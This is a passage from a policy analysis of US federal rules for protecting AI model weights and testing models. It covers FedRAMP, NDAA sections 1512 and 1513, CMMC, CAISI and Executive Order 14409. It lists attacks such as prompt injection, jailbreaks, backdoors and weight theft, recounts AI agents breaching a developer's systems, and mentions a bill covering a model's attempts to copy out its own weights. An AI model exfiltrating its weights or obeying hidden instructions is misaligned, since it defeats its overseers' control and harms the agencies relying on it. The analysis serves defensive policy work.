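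NIST planned to release drafts of a general volume and the predictive AI volume by the end of June 2026, release the other drafts through 2026 and 2027, and finish the series in 2027. On October 20, 2026, the project page still had only the concept paper and the outline. The volumes on generative AI and on developers, which matter most for a service like ChatGPT, come later in the planned order.

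### Turning an overlay into a requirement

Even a finished overlay would not require anyone to protect a model. NIST expects organizations to tailor and apply its controls "on an as-needed basis". A cloud provider could decide that it needed none of them without affecting its certification, unless FedRAMP had made the overlay part of its requirements.

FedRAMP has shown no sign of adopting NIST's AI overlays. Its log of notices and requests for comment has no entry about adopting them up to November 16, 2026. In March 2026, FedRAMP asked for comments on updating the Rev5 baselines, its lists of required controls, across all twenty families in the catalog. It could have added provenance then, but the lists it issued that summer still lacked it. However, NIST had not finished a volume of the overlays that FedRAMP could adopt.

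Supporters of overlays can fairly reply that a single sentence can be enough to turn guidance into a requirement. Rev5 providers must already follow FedRAMP's own guidance when they fill in the blanks in the catalog. FedRAMP could specify that the information a provider protects under SI-7 includes the weights of any model it serves, and every Rev5 provider in Classes C and D would then have to comply.

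OMB's Circular A-130, a standing policy on how agencies manage information, allows them to develop overlays that refine the standard baselines and may be stricter or looser than the originals. FedRAMP cited that passage as part of the authority for its Key Security Indicators, which began as pilot requirements and are now central to 20x. FedRAMP has therefore shown that it can turn this kind of tailoring into binding rules.

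The timing is awkward, however. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the new rules take full effect on January 1, 2027, for existing certifications and new Rev5 ones. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications in June 2027, and NIST hopes to complete its overlays that year. By the time a final overlay exists, most new providers will probably be applying under 20x, where FedRAMP lists SP 800-53 controls only as "related" to each indicator. FedRAMP would then need to write a new indicator or explain that an existing one covers weights. Class D might be a good place to start, because its 20x requirements are still in development. FedRAMP (2026) planned to pilot them in late 2026 and offer the class formally in early 2027.

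### The Defense Department's policy under section 1512

In 2025 the Defense Department's chief information officer published a guide to tailoring the Risk Management Framework, the department's process for authorizing systems, to AI. Tailoring means adjusting a standard set of controls to fit a particular system. Such a guide has much the same weakness as an overlay, because it helps officials who already want to protect a model but does little about those who don't.

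Congress then made the subject compulsory. Section 1512 of the annual defense policy law, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days from December 18, 2025, which is until June 16, 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI. The policy must cover the models used in national defense as well as the systems around them. Congress listed the threats it had in mind:

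- model tampering
- adversarial prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in a document
- jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions
- model extraction, which usually means reconstructing a model by sending it many queries
- model serialization attacks, in which someone hides harmful code in the file that stores a model
- data leakage
- supply chain attacks

This is far more specific than anything in FedRAMP's indicators. It names tampering and manipulation but is less clear about theft. Copying a weight file from a developer's storage differs from extracting a model through queries, though a broad reading of "model extraction" could include both. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems so that they withstand corruption and unauthorized manipulation.

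The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the policy as an extension of existing cybersecurity frameworks, which is very close to arguing that current controls already reach the model. Section 1512 is worded more loosely. It calls for "industry-recognized frameworks" and does not mention SP 800-53 or NIST's overlays. Section 1513 separately covers security requirements for buying AI.

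Congress also ordered a review of how well the department's current practices work, with a report due to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees by August 31, 2026. The report must identify gaps in protection against AI-specific threats, assess the risks of both authorized and unauthorized AI software, and recommend any further powers or money the department needs. Section 1512 does not require the department to publish the report or the policy, so cloud providers and the public may not learn what either contains.

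The policy also binds the department, not the companies that sell to it. Its requirements would apply to a service like ChatGPT Mil only if they appeared in a contract or in DISA's Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide. If DISA added model tampering to that guide, a provider seeking IL5 would have to show how it guards against tampering. Otherwise, each defense organization that uses the service would have to address the risk on its own.

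## The view that developers must prove they can protect their model weights

Section 1512 concerns how the Defense Department secures the AI it uses. Another view is that the government should buy AI only from developers that can prove they protect their model weights, wherever they keep them.

A finished model usually exists in many copies. Some are on the training cluster, in backup storage and on machines researchers use for experiments, and others run in data centers that serve commercial customers. The copy in a government cloud is probably the best guarded, but a thief needs only one copy and can choose the easiest to steal. Suppose a developer keeps nine copies outside the government cloud, each with an independent 2% chance of theft in a given year, while the government's copy has a 0.1% chance. The chance that someone steals at least one is about 17%. Making the government's copy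 perfectly safe would lower that by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Nobody knows the real numbers, but an imbalance of this kind is plausible, and FedRAMP does little to correct it because its scope depends on where federal customer data is handled. Supporters also make an argument about incentives. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513 of the same defense law, says that security requirements in procurement give vendors a market reason to guard against model theft. A company that must show good security to win a contract can use the contract's revenue to offset the cost of that security.

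### What section 1513 requires

The U.S. Congress wrote much of this view into law in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI. The Secretary must then require contractors to follow it by amending the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's rulebook for contracts, or by similar action.

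The framework applies to any AI system that the department acquires, along with "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle". Congress listed these components:

- source code
- the trained system's numerical parameters, "including model weights"
- details of the methods and algorithms behind the system
- the data that went into developing it
- software for evaluating its trustworthiness

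Section 1513 applies to the developer's laboratory far more clearly than FedRAMP's controls do, because it explicitly covers model weights and development. But it applies only to systems the department has acquired. It does not clearly cover unreleased models, although a developer's strongest model is often unreleased and a foreign intelligence service would probably rather steal that one.

The framework must address data poisoning, adversarial tampering, and the exposure or theft of AI systems, as well as continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The provision on insider threats refers to the Defense Department's workforce and does not mention a developer's own engineers, although the provision on theft presumably covers theft by anyone.

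Section 1513 also requires security proportional to the risk to national security or foreign policy if someone stole the model or tampered with it, whereas impact levels depend on the sensitivity of the data in the cloud. A model that answers questions about public documents could run at IL2, yet its weights might need the strongest protection available because a rival state could use them to plan cyberattacks. Guarding against theft is pointless for a model that anyone can download, though tampering with it would still matter.

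The requirements apply to "covered entities", which have a contract or other agreement with the department under which they develop, deploy, store or host covered technology. OpenAI presumably qualifies through ChatGPT Mil, since deploying or hosting a model under such a contract is enough. The department can then tailor requirements to any covered technology the company develops or stores, so the requirements could cover the original weights. A lawyer could object that OpenAI trained its models for the commercial market and so did not develop them "under" a defense contract, but the broader reading seems better.

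The department would find it harder to impose these duties on a developer that only supplies weights to a cloud company, because the department's agreement is with the cloud company. It would have to require the cloud company to pass the duties on. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security*, a law firm's analysis, predicts that the new requirements will extend deep into the supply chain. By contrast, GSA limited subcontractor duties in its civilian contract clause to subcontractors that handle government data.

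Finally, when setting requirements for contractors, the Secretary must weigh the benefit of reducing security risks against the delay to AI development and deployment, and must design the requirements so that the department can compare them openly. It is uncertain how the department will strike this balance. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a January memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins", and concludes that Congress may have to press the department to take risks such as tampering seriously. Lawfare, by contrast, describes AI cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree, since Hegseth's definition of responsible AI includes AI "employed securely". Both could be right if the department supports security in principle but resists any measure that would delay a new model.

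### The top tier and RAND's five security levels

For the most capable models, section 1513 calls for protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". Those systems, which include ones used for intelligence work, are protected to different degrees, so the phrase doesn't set a particular level of security. Some are unclassified and can run at IL5, while others hold top secret material on networks with no connection to the internet.

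The research organization RAND had already proposed a more precise scale. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
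| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

The budgets include the labor of human experts. AI agents can now do some of that work, so an attack of a given strength probably costs less than it did in 2024.

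Congress told the department to prioritize the systems that "highly capable" attackers would most want, and those attackers surely include state agencies. The top tier therefore corresponds to at least SL4. It probably does not extend to SL5, because national security systems do not reliably meet that standard. For example, in 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with legitimate access, copied a large number of secret documents from the National Security Agency (NSA).

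Imitating national security systems is also awkward for a commercial developer. Those systems get much of their protection from isolated networks and staff with security clearances, whereas a commercial model has to run on servers that answer requests from the internet. RAND's suggestions for the higher levels include a physical limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. This works because a weight file is far larger than an answer. A server limited to one megabyte per second could still send several hundred short answers each second, but a thief using the whole connection would need more than 11 days to copy a one-terabyte model, which would give someone a good chance of noticing.

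Congress wanted any extra requirements for the top tier to suit all of the department's software where feasible, but it allowed parts designed specifically for highly capable AI. A limit on outgoing data is a good candidate for an AI-specific requirement, since it would make little sense for most other software.

Developers probably cannot reach the highest levels alone. A company can interview an applicant and check references, but it cannot search intelligence files for signs that a foreign government has recruited that person. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a later RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), therefore recommends sharing intelligence about threats and giving developers more access to the government's programs for vetting staff and testing defenses. Congress has ordered some help of this kind. According to the Congressional Research Service, section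 6601 of the fiscal 2026 law directs the NSA to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by nation states. That guidance is voluntary for developers unless the department builds it into the section 1513 framework.

### The route through CMMC

Congress set no deadline for the framework itself. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI* (2026) explains that the department must write its own timetable, and that the only fixed date was June 16, 2026, 180 days after the law took effect, when the department was due to update Congress on its progress. The update goes to the congressional defense committees, and section 1513 does not require the department to publish it. Contractors may therefore not know how far the work has progressed until the department proposes a rule or asks for their views. It will have to ask for their views at some point, because Congress told it to seek to collaborate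 with industry and academia on the framework.

Congress requires the department to apply the framework to contractors by building it, as far as feasible, as an extension of existing programs, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks whether defense contractors protect sensitive government information on their own systems. Level 1 companies assess themselves against basic requirements. Level 2 companies must meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, and the contract determines whether the company or an outside assessor checks compliance. Government assessors handle Level 3.

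CMMC appeals to those who want developers to prove that their weights are safe, because it examines a contractor's own systems, whereas FedRAMP examines a service the contractor sells. But the scope of both depends on where the government's information is, so a CMMC assessment would normally exclude a research cluster that holds commercial weights and no government information. To carry out section 1513, the department would have to change CMMC's scope as well as add requirements.

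On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended Phase II of CMMC, which would have introduced outside assessments from November 10. Its official announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and said the program was driving innovative companies out of the defense market. The decision drew partly on a Small Business Administration estimate that outside certification could cost a small firm about $593,800, according to Regulatory Oversight (2026). Contracting officers must remove requirements for outside Level 2 assessments and for Level 3 assessments from open solicitations. They must also remove them from existing contracts, either before the next option period or at the next scheduled modification, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*.

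Contractors still have to protect defense information and assess themselves against SP 800-171, and the department conducts some assessments itself. The suspension also leaves section 1513 in place. The department can write AI requirements directly into DFARS, without CMMC, because Congress asked it to use existing programs only to the extent feasible.

The suspension removes most of the proof. If a developer assesses itself, the government learns only that the developer believes, or says it believes, that its weights are safe. A false statement carries legal risk, because under the False Claims Act a company that knowingly deceives the government to obtain payment can owe three times the government's loss. Freshfields describes a steady run of settlements in 2025 with contractors that had accepted cybersecurity terms without meeting them. But the threat works best against careless or dishonest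 companies, and does much less about an honest company that overestimates its defenses, which is a common failing in security.

The reasons for the suspension also do not apply to the companies that section 1513 puts in its top tier. A bill of $593,800 could put a small machine shop out of business, but it would be a negligible expense for a developer that spends billions of dollars on computing. The department could keep the relief for small firms and still require outside assessments of a handful of AI developers.

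The Defense Department has not yet settled what will replace Phase II. By September it had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of them supporting the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wants the program to be more dynamic and to rely less on assessments at a single point in time. That could suit AI developers, whose models and clusters change constantly, and it would fit the continuous monitoring that section 1513 calls for. By late October, the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it*, Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, argues against loosening the standard.

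CMMC's history suggests that contractors will wait a long time for AI rules. CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense law and reached its final form only in autumn 2025, nearly six years later. At the same pace, the section 1513 requirements would arrive around the end of 2031.

### Proposals to make developers report theft

A simpler duty would be to tell the government when someone steals the weights. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed on June 2, would require this of defense contractors that develop or provide models the Secretary designates as "frontier." They would have 72 hours from discovery to tell the Pentagon about stolen weights, poisoned training data or unauthorized changes to a model, and seven days to report a backdoor or similar vulnerability. The Pentagon would then have seven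 days to notify the Armed Services Committees.

The bill goes further than section 1513 in one important respect, because a contractor would have to report incidents involving any model that it "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided". That would apparently include an unreleased model that the department had never bought. The bill also covers credible evidence of attempted theft, and attempts by a model to copy out its own weights. But it sets no standard for preventing theft, and developers would have to report only the incidents they noticed. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and has not become law.

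The annual defense bill for fiscal 2027 addresses incident reporting more broadly. (The House version reuses section numbers 1512 and 1513 for different subjects.) The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposed a program to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The committee's summary describes these as arising from AI systems "within the Department of Defense". Read literally, that excludes a theft from a developer's research cluster. The draft would also create a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, which covers their security and authorization. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a repository for AI system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The repository concerns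 how systems perform, which the theft of a model does not change.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate committee had passed its own. The two chambers were reconciling them, so the final provisions on AI incidents could differ from both.

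### Two incidents in October 2026

Events at two leading developers show why an outsider might want more than a company's assurances. Researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through another company's software, and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. Anthropic said the intruders did not obtain model weights, source code or conversations, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's program for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

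The other incident allegedly involved an insider. On October 9, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights.

Neither incident shows that weights are easy to steal, and the Anthropic case is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the company keeps its weights apart from its business systems and that the separation held. But in both cases the statement that the weights were safe came from the company itself, which would have suffered if they weren't. An agency deciding whether to keep using either company's models had no standard assessment of weight security to check that statement against. The incidents also involved a supplier's software and an employee,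 and a well-guarded government data center does nothing to close either route.

### Cost, delay and companies leaving the defense market

A developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little on protecting its model weights, because their theft can also harm the country. If a rival state steals a model, the developer loses some of its commercial advantage, while the state gains a tool it can use against American hospitals and power companies. Developers already have good reasons to protect their weights, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to produce, so opponents of new requirements can fairly ask what the government would add. Mitch and colleagues found that overseers of security rules in other high-risk industries, such as nuclear power and chemicals, had acted because they believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards.

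A more serious objection is that strict security slows research. An engineer who can now copy a model to another machine in minutes might have to wait for a colleague to approve the request, and experiments on an isolated cluster take longer to set up. But a theft can wipe out a developer's lead over its rivals. Suppose strict security slows development by 5%, or about 18 days a year, and the developer is six months ahead. Judged on lead time alone, the security would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of a theft by more than about 10 percentage points. Section 1513 calls for this kind of comparison, though estimates of the chance of theft will be little better than informed guesses.

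Companies could also respond to strict rules by refusing to sell to the military. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) argues that a proposal to restrict share buybacks by defense contractors could force companies out of the market, but it does not say the same of weight security. Still, the risk is real where a few companies make the best models. Basumallik and colleagues recall the Pentagon's public dispute with Anthropic over contract terms in February 2026, which showed that a leading developer may put defense business at risk over conditions it dislikes. That dispute was not about the cost of security, however. Better security can also help a developer attract banks and other commercial customers.

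Mitch and colleagues compare ways of dealing with this problem. One is an AI extension to FedRAMP, with low, medium and high tiers, that would authorize developers for federal use after an outside audit and could suspend or revoke that authorization. They rate this option medium for security, likely compliance and limiting the burden on industry. But developers could opt out, so the government could not make the requirements too strict without losing participants. Their strictest option would avoid this by applying to every developer of high-risk models, including those that don't sell to the government, but it would need new legislation and place the heaviest burden on industry.

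That legislation looks unlikely for now. An executive order of June 2, 2026, rejected the idea that security requires a new licensing regime for AI development, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Purchasing conditions differ from licenses because a developer can decline them and still sell to everyone else. For the same reason, section 1513 would not affect a developer that stays out of the defense market, even if its weights would be as dangerous in a rival's hands as a Pentagon contractor's.

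## The view that the government should test models before relying on them

Another view is that a government body should test each model before agencies rely on it, separately from FedRAMP's check on the cloud. Good security makes it unlikely that anyone has stolen or altered the model's weights, but it is little evidence of how the model behaves. A developer could guard the weights perfectly and still sell the government a model that obeys instructions hidden in a letter.

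A central tester could get access that a single agency can't. A developer might give one trusted laboratory an unreleased model, a version that no longer refuses dangerous requests, or even the model's weights, but it is unlikely to give these to dozens of agencies. The tester could also use classified knowledge of how foreign intelligence services attack computer systems. Its results would apply to every agency that uses the same version of the model, but each agency would still have to test its own setup, such as an assistant with access to its mailboxes.

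The idea dates back to at least July 2024, when Michael Boyce, who directed the AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security, called for a process like FedRAMP for generative AI, according to CDO Magazine's *GenAI Needs FedRAMP-like Risk Evaluation Program* (2024). He said that OMB had left AI-specific risks to individual agencies because the government had no central mechanism for managing all operational risks. The government now tests many commercial models, but mostly for purposes other than approving them for its own use.

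### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it still appears as CAISI in most documents.

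CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models that were still unreleased. The agreements cover testing before and after release, including in classified environments.

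Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Testers can then see what a model could do for a thief who stole the weights and trained away the refusals. But an agency buys the version with safeguards, so it learns little from these tests about how easily a hidden instruction would manipulate its own assistant.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center concentrates on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors and other covert malicious behavior, but NIST lists that task only for adversaries' systems. This summer, for example, the center assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Foreign models are a sensible place to start, but a spy who wanted to affect federal work would get more from a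 backdoor in an American model that agencies use every day. The center's general task of improving the security of AI systems could include checking such a model for backdoors, though NIST doesn't specifically call for this.

The results have no clear route to the officials who authorize systems. Government experts can take part in evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security, and an authorizing official might hear about a result from a colleague in that group. But NIST's announcement of the agreements doesn't mention FedRAMP or DISA, and it describes no way for a result to enter a certification package.

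CAISI's closest link to FedRAMP is a memorandum it signed with GSA, FedRAMP's parent agency. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop ways to test models on USAi, a platform where agencies can try out AI systems. The two also plan guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA wants clearer and more consistent tests of AI systems "before agencies use them in real-world settings". Better methods would help agencies that now have to design their own tests. However, the announcements do not promise agencies the results of CAISI's own evaluations or make testing a condition of approval.

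CAISI would also struggle to test every model that agencies use. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center lost one director within days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In November the head of NIST was still also serving as the center's acting director.

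By then CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. ABC News, citing two former officials, reported that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the center more prominence and money. Agency officials can consider an evaluation only if it is published or sent to them.

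### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order creates a category called "covered frontier models" for models whose cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, reach a threshold that officials set through a classified process.

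Three departments had 60 days to develop the benchmarks: the Treasury, the Defense Department through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST, and several White House officials. The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold.

The same departments had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model they are building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also help the government choose those partners.

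This process is meant to find models that are unusually good at hacking and to control who gets them first, not to establish whether an agency can rely on a model. A model that was mediocre at hacking but contained a backdoor would fall below the threshold, even if many civil servants used it to write code.

Section 3 of the order, which sets up the scheme, states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. This limit does not stop agencies from requiring a test before they buy a model, and it does not remove the government's powers under other laws.

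The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several weaknesses in the voluntary approach. Major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would also give attackers a new target.

A companion memorandum of June 5, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, comes closer to requiring a check before agencies rely on a model. It directs national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt "are designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Those are good qualities to test for, and robustness would naturally include resistance to crafted inputs. But the Congressional Research Service mentions no particular test or assessor in its summary of the memorandum.

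### What has happened under the order

The government soon showed that it could block access to a model without a licensing rule. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. Sexton (2026) recounts in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that another company had found a jailbreak and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. The government eventually lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision or what had made the model safe.

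This case gives some support to the view that the government should test models. A jailbreak is a form of manipulation, and officials thought this one serious enough to cut off a leading model. But they learned of it from a company and acted without a published standard. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but was treated very differently, and he asks whether the administration's poor relations with Anthropic played a part. A standard test would at least have let people compare the two models.

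The voluntary framework met its August 1 deadline, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. By September 3 federal agencies were facing a lawsuit, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy also criticized the framework. A week later the text was still secret, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

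It makes sense to classify the benchmarks, because they may reveal hacking techniques and because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing who runs the tests, how long they take or what follows from a bad result. An agency told that a model had been through the process would not know whether this was a reason to trust it.

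The process may also be less voluntary than it looks. In August 2026, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* said that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If ARI is right, the government already decides which models may be released but doesn't tell its own agencies what it has learned about them.

### Section 1533 and the Defense Department's models

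Congress came closer to requiring tests of models for the government's own use in section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense law. The section required the Defense Department to set up a cross-functional team by June 2026 and to have a framework for assessing the performance, testing and security of AI models by June 2027.

A single assessment could usefully examine both subjects, because a model that summarizes intelligence reports accurately may still follow an instruction that an enemy has planted in one of them. But if the team takes "security" to mean only the security of the computers that run a model, it will mostly repeat the work behind an impact level.

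The public record does not make clear whether the department formed the team on time. Even a good framework would not affect approvals by itself. DISA could require a model assessment before it grants a provisional authorization, or the officials who authorize individual systems could ask for one. Otherwise, a commander could have a cloud authorization and a model assessment based on different versions of the model.

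The fiscal 2027 defense bill could provide that link. The House Armed Services Committee's draft framework for rapidly deploying models covers their security and authorization, so a testing requirement would fit there.

### Proposals for a model check

Three proposals from 2026 describe in more detail who might do the testing. The first builds directly on Executive Order 14409. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both helps set the benchmarks and decides which models meet them. She proposes giving the technical work to federally funded research and development centers. These are nonprofit or university-run laboratories that do research for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a center run by MITRE.

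Under this proposal, a developer would volunteer a model and the Defense Department would assign it to a suitable center. The center's staff would test the model on isolated computers, possibly with repeated jailbreaking attempts. The staff would then send the department a classified report stating, for each benchmark, whether the model was above the threshold, below it, or undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision.

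Liu compares these centers to FedRAMP's independent assessors. The centers would be more independent in one respect, because they get their money from the government instead of the companies they assess, and may take little outside work.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the program would cost $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, with about 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. That is roughly $0.7–3.3 million per evaluation once the program is running, which would be expensive for one agency that wants a chatbot but a small sum for a result the whole government could share. The Federation prefers the centers to CAISI because CAISI has a small budget and the existing scheme relies heavily on classified work.

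ARI's blueprint goes much further. It would apply to developers that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would test their models and inspect their safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises large banks. The examinations would also cover models that a developer uses only internally.

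Accredited private firms could later take over some of the examinations. To keep those firms independent, ARI would have their fees paid through a fund run by the regulator and limit how much of their income could come from any one developer. The government could also issue emergency orders to stop the development or use of a model. An order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

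Third Way's memo calls for mandatory tests before any frontier model reaches the public. Either CAISI or government-licensed private organizations could run them. In both cases, Sexton would give CAISI at least $100 million a year, up from a current budget he puts at $15 million. He acknowledges that government testers could be slow or come under political pressure, and that private ones might go easy on the companies that pay them.

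| Proposal | Who tests | When | Access | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyce, 2024 | A central process like FedRAMP | Not specified | Not specified | A shared assessment of risk for agencies |
| Federation of American Scientists | Federally funded research centers | Before release to trusted partners, if the developer volunteers | The model, on isolated computers | Evidence for the NSA's decision on whether a model is covered |
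| ARI | Government examiners, later joined by accredited firms | At set points in development and use | Models, including internal ones, and the developer's safety practices | Penalties, and emergency orders subject to court review |
| Third Way | CAISI or licensed private organizations | Before public release, with further checks afterwards | Not specified in detail | A model that fails stays off the market |

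Boyce's idea was mainly about models that the government itself uses, while the other three deal mainly with the danger that a powerful model poses to everyone. But the Federation's proposal would be fairly easy to adapt. The same centers could test whether a model follows hidden instructions, and send the results to FedRAMP and DISA as well as the NSA.

### Dangerous capability and compromise

Critics can fairly object that most of this testing measures what a model can do rather than whether it is secure. A model that can break into a power company's network would score highly on the NSA's benchmarks whether or not someone had tampered with it. A model with a backdoor in its coding advice might get the same score as a clean one. ARI's five areas of risk, which include weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, also leave out the theft of weights and tampering by outsiders.

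Capability tests do help with theft in one way, by showing how useful a model would be to a thief and so how well its developer ought to guard it. Section 1513 requires stronger protection for systems that capable attackers would most want, and the Defense Department could use CAISI's or the NSA's results to decide which models those are. But the tests would not show whether the developer was providing that protection.

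The same testers could add tests for manipulation. They might give each model a thousand documents with hidden instructions and count how many of the instructions it follows. An agency could compare these counts before choosing a product. Tampering is harder to find this way because a tester is unlikely to guess an attacker's trigger.

Some deeper tests require the weights themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, an earlier memo, warns that holding a model for testing creates a new opportunity to steal it. The developer in the earlier example had nine copies outside the government cloud. Adding a tenth in an equally vulnerable testing laboratory would raise the chance that at least one is stolen in a given year from about 17% to 18%.

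The memo therefore recommends a testing facility with no connection to outside networks, built to RAND's highest security level. Other researchers estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for such a facility, far fewer than developers use for training. But the Federation estimates that setting up the whole enlarged center would cost $155–275 million, and a secure facility takes a long time to build. Until one exists, it would be safer to do most testing on the developer's machines.

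A test result also has to be linked to the specific model that was tested. The tester could record a hash of the weight file, and the cloud provider could show that it serves a file with the same hash. This would connect model testing to FedRAMP's existing integrity controls and let an agency know when its provider had replaced the tested weights.

### When a test becomes a license

Opponents of testing before release worry that it will turn into licensing. If developers need the government's approval to sell a model, officials can delay it for political reasons, and small companies may not be able to afford the wait. The suspension of Fable 5 makes this fear reasonable. Sexton draws the opposite conclusion from the same event, arguing that the White House already has a veto over releases, so a law with clear criteria would limit that power.

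The objection is strong against Third Way's plan, which would keep models that fail testing off the market, but much weaker against a test that applies only to the government's own use. A company could then release a model to the public while agencies waited for the results.

Agencies would have to use older models while the government tested new ones. The provider of ChatGPT Enterprise replaced its strongest model within about four months, so a 30-day test would take up roughly a quarter of a model's time as the newest version. The 30-day overlap in GSA's contract clause reduces this problem somewhat, since an agency could keep using the old model until the test was finished.

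A purchasing test could still affect the wider market. Banks and hospitals might refuse a model that had failed a federal test, and a developer in a dispute with the White House might suspect that officials had failed its model on purpose. Publishing the criteria and letting developers challenge a result would make it harder for officials to abuse the test.

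## Whether the approval rules cover a theft of weights at the developer

Most proposals for testing and guarding models are far from becoming rules. Until then, an agency worried about stolen weights must rely on what FedRAMP and the Defense Department already require. A hypothetical case shows how much those requirements cover.

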